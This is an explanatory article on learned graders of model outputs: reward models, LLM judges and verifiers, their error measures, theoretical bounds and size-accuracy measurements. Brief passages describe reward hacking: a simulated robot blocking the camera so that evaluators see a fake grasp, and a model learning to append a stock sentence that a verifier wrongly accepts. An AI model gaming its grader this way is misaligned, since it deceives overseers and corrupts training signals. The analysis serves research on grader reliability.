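# Learned graders of model outputs: how size, training labels and selection affect their error

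## What a learned grader is and how its error is defined

A learned grader is a machine-learning model that scores, ranks or accepts the outputs of other models. Developers use learned graders in evaluation, to score a model's answers so that people don't have to read them all. They also use them in training, where the scores serve as a reward and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce more of what scores well. This kind of training became prominent with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a grader learns to predict their choices. A language model then trains on the grader's scores, because asking people millions of times would be too slow and expensive.

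Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a grader as logic that scores some aspect of an agent's performance, and sorts graders into code-based, model-based and human. Code-based graders, such as string comparisons and unit tests, involve no learning. They are fast, cheap and reproducible, but can reject a valid answer that takes an unexpected form. Model-based graders can handle open-ended text, but they make mistakes that nobody programmed into them and need calibrating against human graders. Whether a bigger grader makes fewer mistakes depends partly on how mistakes and size are defined.

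### Reward models, judges and verifiers

Suppose a model is asked when a train will arrive if it leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes. One answer, *a*, correctly says that 95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes, so the train arrives at 16:15. Another answer, *b*, is written more warmly but gives 16:05.

A reward model gives each answer a single numerical score, say 1.8 for *a* and 0.7 for *b*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual way to build one, which is to add a small linear layer to a pretrained language model. This layer converts the model's internal state at the last token (a word or word fragment) of the answer into the score.

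A judge is a language model working from written instructions. Its prompt would contain the train question, both answers and a request to compare them for accuracy and helpfulness. The judge might then write that *b* is wrong by ten minutes and choose *a*. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this pairwise comparison from single-answer grading, in which the judge scores one answer alone, and from reference-guided grading, in which the prompt also includes a worked solution. The number of possible pairs grows quickly as models are added, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. Single-answer grading avoids this growth, but it can miss small differences between answers, and its scores may shift when the judge model is replaced.

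A verifier returns "correct" or "incorrect", and for answer *a* it should return "correct". A learned verifier usually computes a probability that the answer is correct, which a threshold converts into a verdict. Its training data can be single answers labelled right or wrong, rather than pairs. Some verifiers mark each step of a solution separately. Others are ordinary programs, such as answer-matching rules and unit tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, covers these programs alongside model-based verifiers, and the same definitions of error rate apply to all of them.

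Papers use overlapping names for learned graders. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls both reward models and judges "weak verifiers". The RLHF textbook treats "generative reward modeling" as another name for judging by language model, whereas *RightDiff* (2026) distinguishes "generative reward models", which write out a judgment before choosing, from "judges", which are off-the-shelf models without task-specific training. A grader's output and training data are a safer guide to what it is than its name.

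### From comparisons to scores

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on either. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a labeller prefers *a* to *b* at

P(*a* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(*a*) − r(*b*)))).

With scores of 1.8 and 0.7 the difference is 1.1 and the probability is about 0.75. Equal scores give 0.5.

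To fit a reward model, developers adjust its parameters so that the choices in the data become as probable as possible. For each pair they minimize the logistic loss,

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected) = log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))).

The loss on this pair is 0.29 if the labeller chose *a* and 1.39 if the labeller chose *b*. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score difference is one minus the probability assigned to the labeller's choice, so a vote for *a* widens the gap with strength 0.25 and a vote for *b* narrows it with strength 0.75. Three votes for *a* and one for *b* therefore cancel, so training settles on a gap of 1.1 if labellers split three to one in favour of *a*.

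A score gap therefore reflects how consistently labellers prefer one answer to the other, not how much better that answer is. A trivial improvement that everyone notices produces a larger gap than an important one that divides people.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both does not change the result. The two answers in a training pair normally respond to the same prompt, so the constant can differ between prompts. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, fix the constant by requiring the scores for each prompt to sum to zero. Without such a convention, a score of 1.8 on the train question cannot be compared with a score of 1.2 on a question about tax law, and the training data alone does not justify a single cut-off for "good enough".

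Bradley-Terry also gives each answer a single number, which rules out cycles in which a group prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*, though real groups can have such preferences. Alternatives include the Thurstonian model, which replaces the logistic curve with the normal distribution, and variants that allow ties.

### Counting mistakes

The standard measure for a grader that ranks outputs is pairwise accuracy, the share of output pairs in which the grader picks the one labelled better. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the probability that the grader's score difference has the same sign as the true difference, for pairs drawn from a stated distribution. The size of the score difference doesn't matter, so putting the better answer ahead by 0.01 counts the same as putting it ahead by 5. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy on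 pairs, but some tests group one good output with several worse ones and count the grader as correct only if it scores the good one above all the others. With three worse outputs, guessing gives 25%, so accuracies from the two formats are not comparable.

For a grader that accepts or rejects, there are two ways to be wrong. Suppose a verifier checks 200 outputs, of which 80 are good:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
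|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Bad outputs | 24 | 96 | 120 |

The false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs that the verifier accepts, 24/120 = 0.20. The false-negative rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects, 8/80 = 0.10. The two combine into

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate = 1 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.70.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) credits this index to the statistician Youden, who published it in 1950. A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier that flips a coin has J = 0, and so does one that accepts everything, since its false-positive rate is 1 and its false-negative rate is 0. A verifier with a negative J accepts bad outputs at a higher rate than good ones. If accepted outputs get a reward of 1 and rejected ones get 0, J is the average reward for good outputs minus the average reward for bad ones, which here is 0.90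 − 0.20 = 0.70.

Unlike J, accuracy depends on the share of good outputs in the set. This verifier is right on 168 of 200 outputs, or 84%. If its two error rates stay the same on a harder set with only 10 good outputs in 200, it accepts 9 good outputs and 38 bad ones. J is still 0.70, but about four-fifths of the outputs it accepts are bad, up from a quarter. A verifier that rejected all 200 would have an accuracy of 95% and a J of zero.

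J weighs the two errors equally. A verifier with a false-positive rate of 0.30 that never rejects a good output also has J = 0.70, but someone screening medical advice would not consider the two verifiers interchangeable. If a verifier outputs probabilities, moving the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other, so each value of J applies to only one threshold. A separate statistic, kappa, measures agreement between raters after subtracting the agreement expected by chance.

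### Three gaps

All these measures compare a grader with something, and studies differ in what that something is. Three quantities are easy to confuse:

- The *fit gap* is the disagreement between the grader and the labels it learns from.
- The *label gap* is the disagreement between those labels and the standard that the developers intended.
- The *true gap* is the disagreement between the grader and that intended standard.

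Developers can measure the fit gap directly, ideally on fresh labels from the same source, but they care about the true gap, which can be much larger. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs of factual answers, and the more accurate answer in each pair is supposed to win. In 200 of the pairs, the less accurate answer includes an impressive list of invented references. The labellers have no time to look the references up, so they choose that answer every time. They label the other 800 pairs correctly. A reward model that learns to reproduce every label has a fit gap of zero and a pairwise accuracy of 100% against its labels, but its true gap is 20%. A larger model or another million labels from the same people would not help, because the grader has already learned everything those labels contain.

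When each verdict has two possible values, a grader that disagrees with a wrong label is right. The true gap therefore equals the fit gap plus the label gap, minus twice the share of cases where the grader disagrees with a wrong label. With a fit gap of 5% and a label gap of 20%, the true gap can be anywhere from 15% to 25%, so the grader can be more accurate than its own labels.

An early example of a label gap came from robotics. In OpenAI's *learning from human preferences*, people evaluated a simulated robot whose task was to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen, and the evaluators approved. Their labels recorded how the scene looked from one angle rather than whether the robot had grasped the object. With text, the mismatch is often less clear. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) points to differences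 between the criteria researchers have in mind and how annotators interpret them. High agreement among labellers does not rule out a label gap, since people can agree on the wrong label.

The same distinction applies when the labels come from another model. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) places an unattainable oracle, which would always return the true verdict, at the top of a hierarchy of verifiers. "Golden" verifiers, strong language models that serve as the reference, come next, followed by the cheaper verifiers that supply rewards during training. Agreement between a cheap verifier and a golden one does not show how far either is from the oracle.

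Even the oracle depends on a decision about what the grader should reward. Gupta and Joshi note that if a mathematics verifier should reward valid reasoning, then accepting a right answer reached through faulty steps is a false positive. If only the final answer matters, accepting it is correct. The verifier's error rate therefore depends on this decision, even when its behaviour stays the same.

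### What "size" can mean

The most common measure of a grader's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. Parameter count is a rough proxy for capacity, the range of grading functions that a class of models can represent. Capacity matters for a grader's error, which theorists split into approximation error, which remains in the best grader of the class even with unlimited data, and estimation error, which comes from having finite data.

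Width and depth describe how a network arranges its parameters. Luo and colleagues define width as the size of the largest layer and depth as the number of layers, and treat both as separate from the number of parameters. A plain fully connected network has roughly depth times width squared parameters, so a network with ten layers of width 1,000 and one with forty layers of width 500 both have about 10 million, but they can represent different functions.

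Most graders start from a pretrained language model, and what that model has already learned is a third sense of size. Two models with 8 billion parameters can differ greatly in this sense if one was pretrained on more or better text, or on far more mathematics. Training on grading data may adjust very few parameters. If the model's internal state has 4,096 dimensions and developers train only the added linear layer, they adjust about 4,000 values out of 8 billion. The grader can then use what the large model learned in pretraining, but it can learn only a limited amount from its labels.

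Finally, graders differ in the computation they spend on each judgment, which is roughly proportional to the parameter count times the number of tokens processed. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) contrasts direct evaluators, which map an answer directly to a score, with reasoning evaluators, which write an analysis first. A 70-billion-parameter direct evaluator that reads a 500-token answer does about half the computation of an 8-billion-parameter judge that reads the same answer and then writes 8,000 tokens about it. *RM-R1* (2025) holds the parameter count fixed by using one 14-billion-parameter base model, and trains a separate version of the grader for each token limit, from 512 to 8,192 tokens per judgment. Developers can also sample several verdicts from a judge and take a majority vote, but this doesn't help with a direct evaluator that returns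 the same score every time.

"A larger grader is more accurate" could mean four or five different things, depending on which quantity "larger" refers to. These quantities often rise together, because laboratories train their bigger models on more text and give them more demanding tasks. Comparing a small grader with a large one from a different model family usually changes several of them at once.

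### Error on the outputs that matter

A grader's error rate is an average over a particular set of outputs, and the outputs it grades in use may be quite different. Razin and colleagues stress that reward model benchmarks contain diverse prompts with fixed answers, whereas during RLHF the reward model scores only answers to the training prompts, written by the current version of the model being trained.

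How much each mistake matters also depends on how the grader is used. Suppose four answers have the true order *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, and a developer keeps only the one with the highest score. A grader that ranks them *b*, *a*, *c*, *d* gets five of the six pairs right (83%), but the developer keeps the second-best answer. A grader that ranks them *a*, *d*, *c*, *b* gets only three pairs right, no better than guessing, but the developer keeps the best answer. For this use, only mistakes about which answer ranks first affect the result. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about training. In a simplified mathematical setting, wrong rewards have a negligible effect over a limited training time if the outputs that receive them are improbable enough at the start.

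Mistakes with a pattern are more worrying. Suppose the verifier that accepted 24 of 120 bad outputs accepts any output, good or bad, that ends with the sentence "I have double-checked this result", and that those 24 were exactly the bad outputs with that ending. The false-positive rate of 0.20 is then the share of bad outputs in the test set that ended with the sentence. If a model trained against this verifier starts ending every answer with it, the false-positive rate on the model's outputs is 1 and J is 0, although the verifier has not changed.

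## Grader size, limited expressive power and limited data

Suppose a developer builds a grader for the train question that scores each answer by a weighted sum of its length and the number of polite phrases in it. This grader can't check the arithmetic whatever its weights, so a million more comparisons would only help the developer estimate the best weights more precisely. Another developer trains a neural network that could represent the arithmetic, but has only 50 comparisons to train it on, and in most of them the correct answer happens to be the longer one. The network may well learn to prefer long answers, but in this case more comparisons would help.

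The weighted sum suffers from approximation error and the network from estimation error. A developer can often tell which error is larger by comparing a grader's loss on its training comparisons with its loss on new ones. The weighted sum does about equally badly on both, whereas the network does well on the 50 comparisons it was trained on and much worse on new ones. Making a grader larger tends to lower approximation error and raise estimation error, so the effect of size depends on how much training data there is.

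### Splitting the excess loss

Luo and colleagues make this precise for reward models. Let L be a grader's average logistic loss over every comparison it might face, and L̂ its average loss on the N training comparisons. Only L̂ is observable. Let T be the true reward, B the grader with the lowest L in the model class, and F the fitted grader, which has the lowest L̂ in the class. Even T has a positive loss, because labellers disagree: if they split three to one on a pair, the lowest possible average loss on it is 0.56. The quantity of interest is therefore the excess loss, L(F) − L(T). Adding and subtracting the same terms gives

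L(F) − L(T) = [L(F) − L̂(F)] + [L̂(F) − L̂(B)] + [L̂(B) − L(B)] + [L(B) − L(T)].

The bracket L̂(F) − L̂(B) is zero or negative, because training chose F for its low loss on exactly these comparisons. The brackets on either side of it each compare the true loss of one grader with its training loss, so neither can exceed the largest such gap anywhere in the class. Hence

excess loss ≤ 2 × (largest gap between L and L̂ in the class) + [L(B) − L(T)].

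The last bracket is the approximation error, and the rest bounds the estimation error. If T has a loss of 0.56, B of 0.58 and F of 0.63, the excess loss is 0.07, of which 0.02 is approximation error and 0.05 is estimation error. Ten times as many comparisons would reduce the estimation error but not the approximation error.

The bound covers the gap for every grader in the class, though only one goes into use, because training picks the grader that looks best on the sample. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that the chosen one did well by chance. For a single grader chosen in advance, the gap shrinks like 1/√N, much as the error of an opinion poll does. With K candidates, the guarantee worsens by a factor of roughly √(log K). A network has infinitely many possible settings, so Luo and colleagues replace them with a finite set of representatives, chosen so that every network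 in the class gives nearly the same scores as one of them. The logarithm of the number of representatives grows roughly as depth times parameter count, so the bound on estimation error scales as √(depth × parameters / N).

The argument requires F to minimize the training loss exactly. If training stops 0.01 above the minimum, the bound on excess loss rises by 0.01. Luo and colleagues leave this optimization error out of their analysis.

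### What the bounds assume

Luo and colleagues need assumptions about the true reward and the data to derive rates from the inequality. Every prompt is a point with d coordinates between 0 and 1, and every prompt has the same finite set of possible answers. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model or a similar one, and the true reward is bounded. For each answer, the true reward varies smoothly with the prompt, and a number b measures how smoothly. Roughly, b = 1 means that the reward cannot change faster than some fixed rate, and b = 2 means that its slope cannot either.

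The comparisons must also connect the answers well. The simplest way is to compare every pair of answers enough times, but the theory doesn't require this. A star design, in which labellers compare every answer with one common answer, does as well up to a constant factor. A chain, in which they compare each answer only with its neighbours, does much worse when there are many answers. For example, suppose labellers compare answer 1 with answer 2 and answer 2 with answer 3 a thousand times each, but compare answer 3 with answer 4 only once. The score of answer 4 then depends on a single vote. The average loss can still be low, because comparisons involving answer 4 are rare, but the guarantee on the scores is useless.

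### Balancing depth against data

Ignoring logarithmic factors throughout, if the network's width is fixed and its depth grows in proportion to a number M, the bound on approximation error falls as M^(−2b/d). A heuristic argument explains the exponent. Dividing the space of prompts into small cubes with side h gives about h^(−d) cubes, and simple formulas inside each cube can match a function of smoothness b to within about h^b. A depth-M ReLU network (one whose units output zero for negative inputs) can handle about M² cubes, so h is about M^(−2/d) and the error is about M^(−2b/d).

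At fixed width, the parameter count also grows in proportion to M, so the bound on estimation error grows as √(M × M / N) = M/√N. Increasing the width instead would give the same rates, but the parameter count would grow as M² rather than M, so Luo and colleagues prefer deep networks to wide ones.

The best depth, up to a constant, makes the two bounds equal:

M^(−2b/d) = M/√N, so M^(1 + 2b/d) = N^(1/2), so M = N^(d/(2d + 4b)).

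Substituting this into M/√N gives a total bound on excess loss of order N^(−b/(d + 2b)). If the scores are bounded and the comparisons connect the answers well, any error in the scores raises the loss by at least a constant times the square of that error, so the squared error of the scores has a bound of the same order.

With d = 10 and b = 2, the bound falls as N^(−1/7). Halving it takes 2^7 = 128 times the data, and the depth has to grow by a factor of 128^(5/14), or about 5.7. Since this is squared error, halving the typical error of a score takes 128² = 16,384 times the data. Other values of d and b give very different results:

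| Input dimension d | Smoothness b | Bound falls as | Data needed to halve it | Depth needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | N^(−1/3) | 8 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 | 2 | N^(−1/7) | 128 times | 5.7 times |
| 10 | 10 | N^(−1/3) | 8 times | 1.4 times |
| 50 | 2 | N^(−1/27) | 134 million times | 5,800 times |

Learning is harder in more dimensions because the reward can vary in more directions, and easier when the reward is smoother because each comparison gives information about a larger neighbourhood.

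The total error changes less when a network is shallower than the balance point than when it is deeper. With d = 10 and b = 2 again, and each error equal to 1 at the balance point, the total there is 2. It is 1.82 for a network half as deep and 1.99 for one a quarter as deep, but 2.76 for one twice as deep. The exact optimum depends on constants that nobody knows in practice, but a moderate mistake about depth adds little error.

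### An upper bound is not a forecast

The constants that these rates leave out are enormous. With d = 10, b = 2 and 16,384 comparisons between two possible answers, the theorem's recipe gives a network about a million units wide and 48,384 layers deep, with around 5 × 10^16 parameters. The bound on squared error is about 2.7 million, even without several of its constants, one of which the theorem does not specify. The true scores in Luo and colleagues' simulation lie between −2 and 2, so the bound is too loose to predict the error, and the network is too large to be practical.

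The exponent is pessimistic too. In ordinary regression, where the learner sees noisy scores instead of comparisons, the best possible rate for squared error under the same kind of smoothness is N^(−2b/(d + 2b)), or N^(−2/7) in the worked case. At that rate, halving the error takes about 11 times as much data, rather than 128 times. *Deep Ranking with Heterogeneous Effects* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that deep networks can reach such optimal rates under certain smoothness assumptions.

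Other analyses of learning from comparisons give different exponents. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) bounds the error in the predicted choice probabilities. For d = 10 and b = 2, its exponent is 1/6 or 2/7, depending on whether a further regularity constant is 0 or 1. The exponents differ because the analyses use different assumptions, error measures and proof methods, so the differences are not evidence that one network learns faster than another. The figure of 128 is the factor by which the data must grow to halve the upper bound on the error. A real grader's error may be lower than the bound and may fall much faster.

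However, tighter proofs would not remove approximation error from the bounds. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a lower bound on any learner's worst-case error, and that bound includes a separate term for the mismatch between the model class and the true reward.

### A simulation with networks of different sizes

Luo and colleagues also trained networks with widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13, on 16,384 simulated comparisons each, and repeated every configuration 50 times. Each prompt was a random point with ten coordinates and had two possible answers. They measured regret, the true reward lost by choosing the answer the grader scores higher. If the answers have true rewards of 1.5 and −1.5 and the grader scores the worse one higher, the regret on that prompt is 3.

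Regret fell as the networks became wider and deeper, stayed close to its minimum over a broad range of sizes, then rose again for the largest. The same pattern appeared whether the simulated labellers followed the Bradley-Terry or the Thurstonian model, and with two other reward functions. The paper gives the largest parameter count as about 20 million, but its formula gives about 200 million for 13 layers of width 4,096, or some 12,000 parameters per training comparison.

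The results fit the theory qualitatively, and the flat region helps developers, who never know how smooth the true reward is. But the experiment does not test the rates, because it used the same number of comparisons throughout. The target was also easier than the worst case the theorem covers, since the true reward depended on the ten coordinates only through a single weighted sum. Luo and colleagues attribute the rise at large sizes to estimation error, which is plausible, but very deep plain networks are also hard to train, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

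Regret has a weaker guarantee than squared error. Without further assumptions, the bound on regret is proportional to the cube root of the bound on squared error, so a rate of N^(−1/7) for squared error becomes N^(−1/21) for regret. The regret bound improves if labellers have clear preferences on most prompts, an assumption that Luo and colleagues express as a margin condition.

### Assuming approximation error away

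Many theoretical results on reward learning look far more encouraging, because they assume that the model class contains the true reward. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of d features, which a known function computes from the prompt and answer, so only the weights are unknown. The approximation error is then zero. The mean squared error of the fitted score differences on the training pairs falls as d/N, so doubling the data halves it, whatever the dimension.

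In a language model, these features would be the internal state just below the output layer. With 4,096 features and 80,000 comparisons, d/N is about 0.05. This rate is also optimal, up to constants, if the reward is linear. But the bound's constant grows exponentially with the range of the scores, so the bound doesn't predict the actual error either.

The linearity assumption matters because if people's preferences depend on the features in some other way, the error has a floor that no amount of data removes, and the d/N rate only describes how fast the weights approach the best linear approximation. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume instead that the true human reward generally lies outside the model class. The best grader in the class then depends on which outputs it has to score, just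 as the best straight line through a curve depends on which part of the curve the points come from. Approximation error can therefore grow when the outputs change, even if the grader's architecture stays the same. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, take the grader's squared error on the training distribution as given, without analysing its sources, and multiply its square root by a factor for how far the outputs have moved from that distribution.

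### Why large pretrained graders can learn from few labels

A grader with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, trained on 80,000 comparisons, has 100,000 parameters per comparison. For this grader, √(depth × parameters / N), where N is the number of comparisons, is about 1,800. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.69, so a guarantee of this size tells us nothing useful. Graders of roughly this size still learn to rank answers they have never seen, so parameter count alone doesn't determine whether a grader merely memorizes its labels.

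Part of the mismatch comes from the setting. Luo and colleagues assume a fixed list of answers, and their bound grows with the length of that list, which for a language model would include every possible text. The comparisons are also extremely sparse. Sun and colleagues point out that estimating a separate score for each of n items takes at least on the order of n log n comparisons, whereas a typical preference dataset uses each answer only once, giving n/2 comparisons. For 100,000 answers, that is 50,000 comparisons, while separate scores would need something like a million. By contrast, they cite 1.7 million comparisons among only 130 models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots.

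A reward model avoids this by computing each score from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer, instead of estimating each score separately. A vote on one answer therefore also changes the scores of answers with similar embeddings. Sun and colleagues prove that a suitably sized network that takes a known embedding as input converges to the true reward, up to an additive constant, as the number of comparisons grows. Their proof assumes that the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding and that training comes close to the best possible fit. Three explanations for why language-model graders need so few comparisons build on this idea, but each has been only partly proved.

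**Pretraining.** A language model has already learned to represent grammar, facts and some arithmetic before it is trained on any comparisons. It doesn't have to learn from the labels what a correct arrival time is, only that people prefer correct ones. If the developers freeze the model and train just a linear layer, the relevant dimension is the 4,096 features rather than the 8 billion parameters, and the theorem of Zhu and colleagues applies, provided the reward is linear in those features. The theorem doesn't prove that pretraining produces features with this property, so it has to be assumed. The theorem also doesn't cover the common practice of training the whole network. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that the features can change during reward learning in InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that motivates their analysis.

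**Low effective dimension.** The reward may depend on far fewer quantities than the input contains. Li, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that some smooth map compresses the input to k numbers and that the reward is a smooth function of those numbers. They prove that a ReLU network of the right size then has a squared error of order N^(−b/(b + k)), ignoring logarithms, where N is the amount of data and b is the smoothness of both functions. The exponent depends on k but not on the size of the raw input. With b = 2, halving the bound takes 64 times the data if k = 10, but only 4 times if k = 2. The map does not have to be given to the network in advance.

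The theorem holds only if such a map exists, and the case for that is empirical. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which pretrained language models have a low intrinsic dimension, and *Alignment is Localized* (2025) notes that fine-tuning often works within a small subspace of a model's parameters or internal states. The popular method LoRA (low-rank adaptation) relies on this. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, it can learn an update with 65,536 adjustable values instead of 16.8 million by restricting the change to eight directions. *From Weights to Words* (2026) imposes a low dimension deliberately. In its method, people explain their choices, a language model condenses the reasons into a few named dimensions, and the grader can be restricted to the parts of its representation that encode them. This reduces the data needed but introduces approximation error for any reason that people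 acted on but did not mention.

**Implicit regularization.** Training may reach only a small fraction of the functions a network can represent. In linear regression with more weights than data points, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent with a small enough step converges to the one closest to its starting point. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained model and usually makes few passes over the comparisons, so by analogy it should end at a grader close to that model rather than at an arbitrary one that fits the labels.

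Rademacher complexity is a measure of capacity that takes this into account. It captures how well the graders in a class can fit random labels. For weighted sums whose weight vector has length at most R, on features whose vector has length at most S, it is at most RS/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. This bound doesn't depend on the number of weights. If RS = 10 and there are 80,000 comparisons, the bound is 0.035 whether the grader has 4,096 weights or 4 million. Ackermann and colleagues use Rademacher complexity in their bound and note that it shrinks to zero with more data for models with a bounded norm.

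The regression result and the bound for weighted sums are theorems. Applying them to a transformer with billions of parameters is an analogy, because none of these proofs shows that fine-tuning keeps the network's norm small enough for the bound to be informative. Experiments on double descent, in which error falls again once a model is large enough to fit all its labels, also give reason to distrust parameter counts.

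### Preferences that no score can fit

Pretraining and scale can make approximation error small, but the decomposition so far assumes that a true reward exists and that the labels follow it. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Direct preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but it still predicts each choice from the difference between two scores, so the paper's argument also applies to reward models.

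The log-odds of a choice between two answers are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that people choose one to the probability that they choose the other. If the log-odds are differences between scores, they must sum to zero around any three answers. Suppose a third of labellers rank three answers X, Y, Z, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Each labeller is consistent, but two-thirds of the group prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z and two-thirds prefer Z to X, so the log-odds around the three answers sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.1. The best scoring function gives all three answers the same score, which leaves an excess loss of 0.057 per comparison.

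Preferences can be impossible to fit with scores even when they contain no cycles. If 60% of people prefer X to Y and 60% prefer Y to Z, Bradley-Terry implies that 69% prefer X to Z. If 90% prefer X to Z instead, the majority preferences still rank X first, Y second and Z last, but no scores can reproduce all three percentages. Wills and colleagues therefore split the excess loss into approximation error, estimation error and a structural error that measures how far the preferences are from fitting any score. They prove that larger ReLU networks can make the approximation error as small as desired but do not change the structural error.

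They also apply a standard inequality, which shows that a grader's pairwise accuracy against the labels falls short of the best possible by at most √(2 × excess loss). An excess loss of 0.02 therefore guarantees accuracy within 20 percentage points of the best possible. In the three-answer cycle, the inequality allows a shortfall of up to 34 points. The actual shortfall is 17 points, because equal scores amount to guessing and get 50%, while a predictor that could judge each pair separately would get 67%.

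Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the excess loss of a score computed from an embedding into two parts. One comes from treating different answers as identical, and the other comes from preferences that no score can reproduce, such as cycles. They argue that a richer embedding lowers the first part but can raise the second, because it distinguishes more answers and so exposes more cycles. In experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate embedding dimension.

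If the richer embedding keeps everything in the poorer one, it cannot raise the lowest loss that a scoring function could reach, because the function can ignore the added features. Any increase in the best scoring function's agreement cost is then no larger than the fall in the embedding loss. When the measured total loss rises again at high dimension, the cause is probably estimation error, meaning that the scoring function was harder to fit with the available data.

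## What measurements show about grader size and accuracy

Theoretical bounds are too loose to predict how much accuracy a larger grader would gain, so developers have to measure it. In most experiments, larger graders are more accurate, but the gain ranges from more than 20 percentage points to nothing, depending on the task, the training data and how much the grader reasons before giving its verdict.

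### Early estimates

One of the first estimates came from WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI model that answered questions with the help of web searches. Doubling the parameters of its reward model raised pairwise accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points, and doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, a developer would need a reward model about 23 times as large to match the gain from doubling the data.

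At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. On comparisons of how helpful two answers were, accuracy roughly followed the formula

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10^11) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. The paper does not give the base of the logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm, then with 80,000 comparisons the formula predicts an accuracy of 65.7% for the smallest model and 71.5% for the largest. With base 10, the figures are 69.3% and 71.8%. The natural logarithm is the likelier reading, since it makes a doubling of parameters worth about 0.5 points, close to the WebGPT figure, rather than 0.2. Even so, a 4,000-fold increase in size gains only about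 6 points. In either base, doubling the comparisons is worth as much as making the model 4.4 times larger.

No such formula fitted a second dataset, of people's comparisons between summaries. On that dataset, the learning curves changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion. Bai and colleagues suggest this may be related to the 6-billion-parameter model that wrote the summaries.

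The benefit of more training data also varies between datasets, so a formula fitted to one dataset is a poor guide to another. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on growing portions of four public datasets. On all four, the 7-billion-parameter models gained less from each doubling of the data than the smaller models did. The gains were largest on a dataset about safety, at 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling. On RewardBench, a benchmark of tasks that may lie outside the training data, training on more comparisons often didn't improve scores and sometimes lowered them.

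### One family of judges, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters

A prompted judge needs no grading data, so comparing judges of different sizes does not depend on how many labels each one learned from. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares four models from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family, with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on four sets of human-labelled judgments. LLMBar contains pairs in which the worse answer looks good but fails to do what the user asked. PandaLM covers a broad mix of instructions, and the Chatbot Arena sample contains votes by visitors to that site. In Judge's Verdict, the judge gives one of three grades to a single answer to a technical question. The table gives the share of correct verdicts, with 95% confidence intervals for the Qwen3 judges.

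| Dataset | Examples | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge of any family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 419 | 0.463 (0.416–0.511) | 0.678 (0.632–0.721) | 0.900 (GLM-5.1) |
| PandaLM | 894 | 0.779 (0.751–0.805) | 0.769 (0.740–0.795) | 0.857 (MiniMax-M2.7) |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 | 0.625 (0.604–0.646) | 0.688 (0.667–0.708) | 0.742 (mimo-v2-pro) |
| Judge's Verdict | 200 | 0.595 (0.526–0.661) | 0.530 (0.461–0.598) | 0.680 (GLM-5.1) |

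Larger judges were much more accurate on LLMBar, where the smallest did no better than chance, and modestly more accurate on Chatbot Arena. On the other two datasets, the largest judge scored slightly lower than the smallest, though the intervals overlap. On LLMBar, 15 of the 21 points of improvement came with the first increase in size, to the 4-billion-parameter judge, which scored 0.617.

Yang and colleagues tested whether each judge's accuracy differed from the next larger one's by more than chance, using only the examples that one judge got right and the other got wrong. They ran 18 of these tests, including those on a second model family. About one in 18 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so they applied a correction that sets a stricter threshold. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters passed, on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena.

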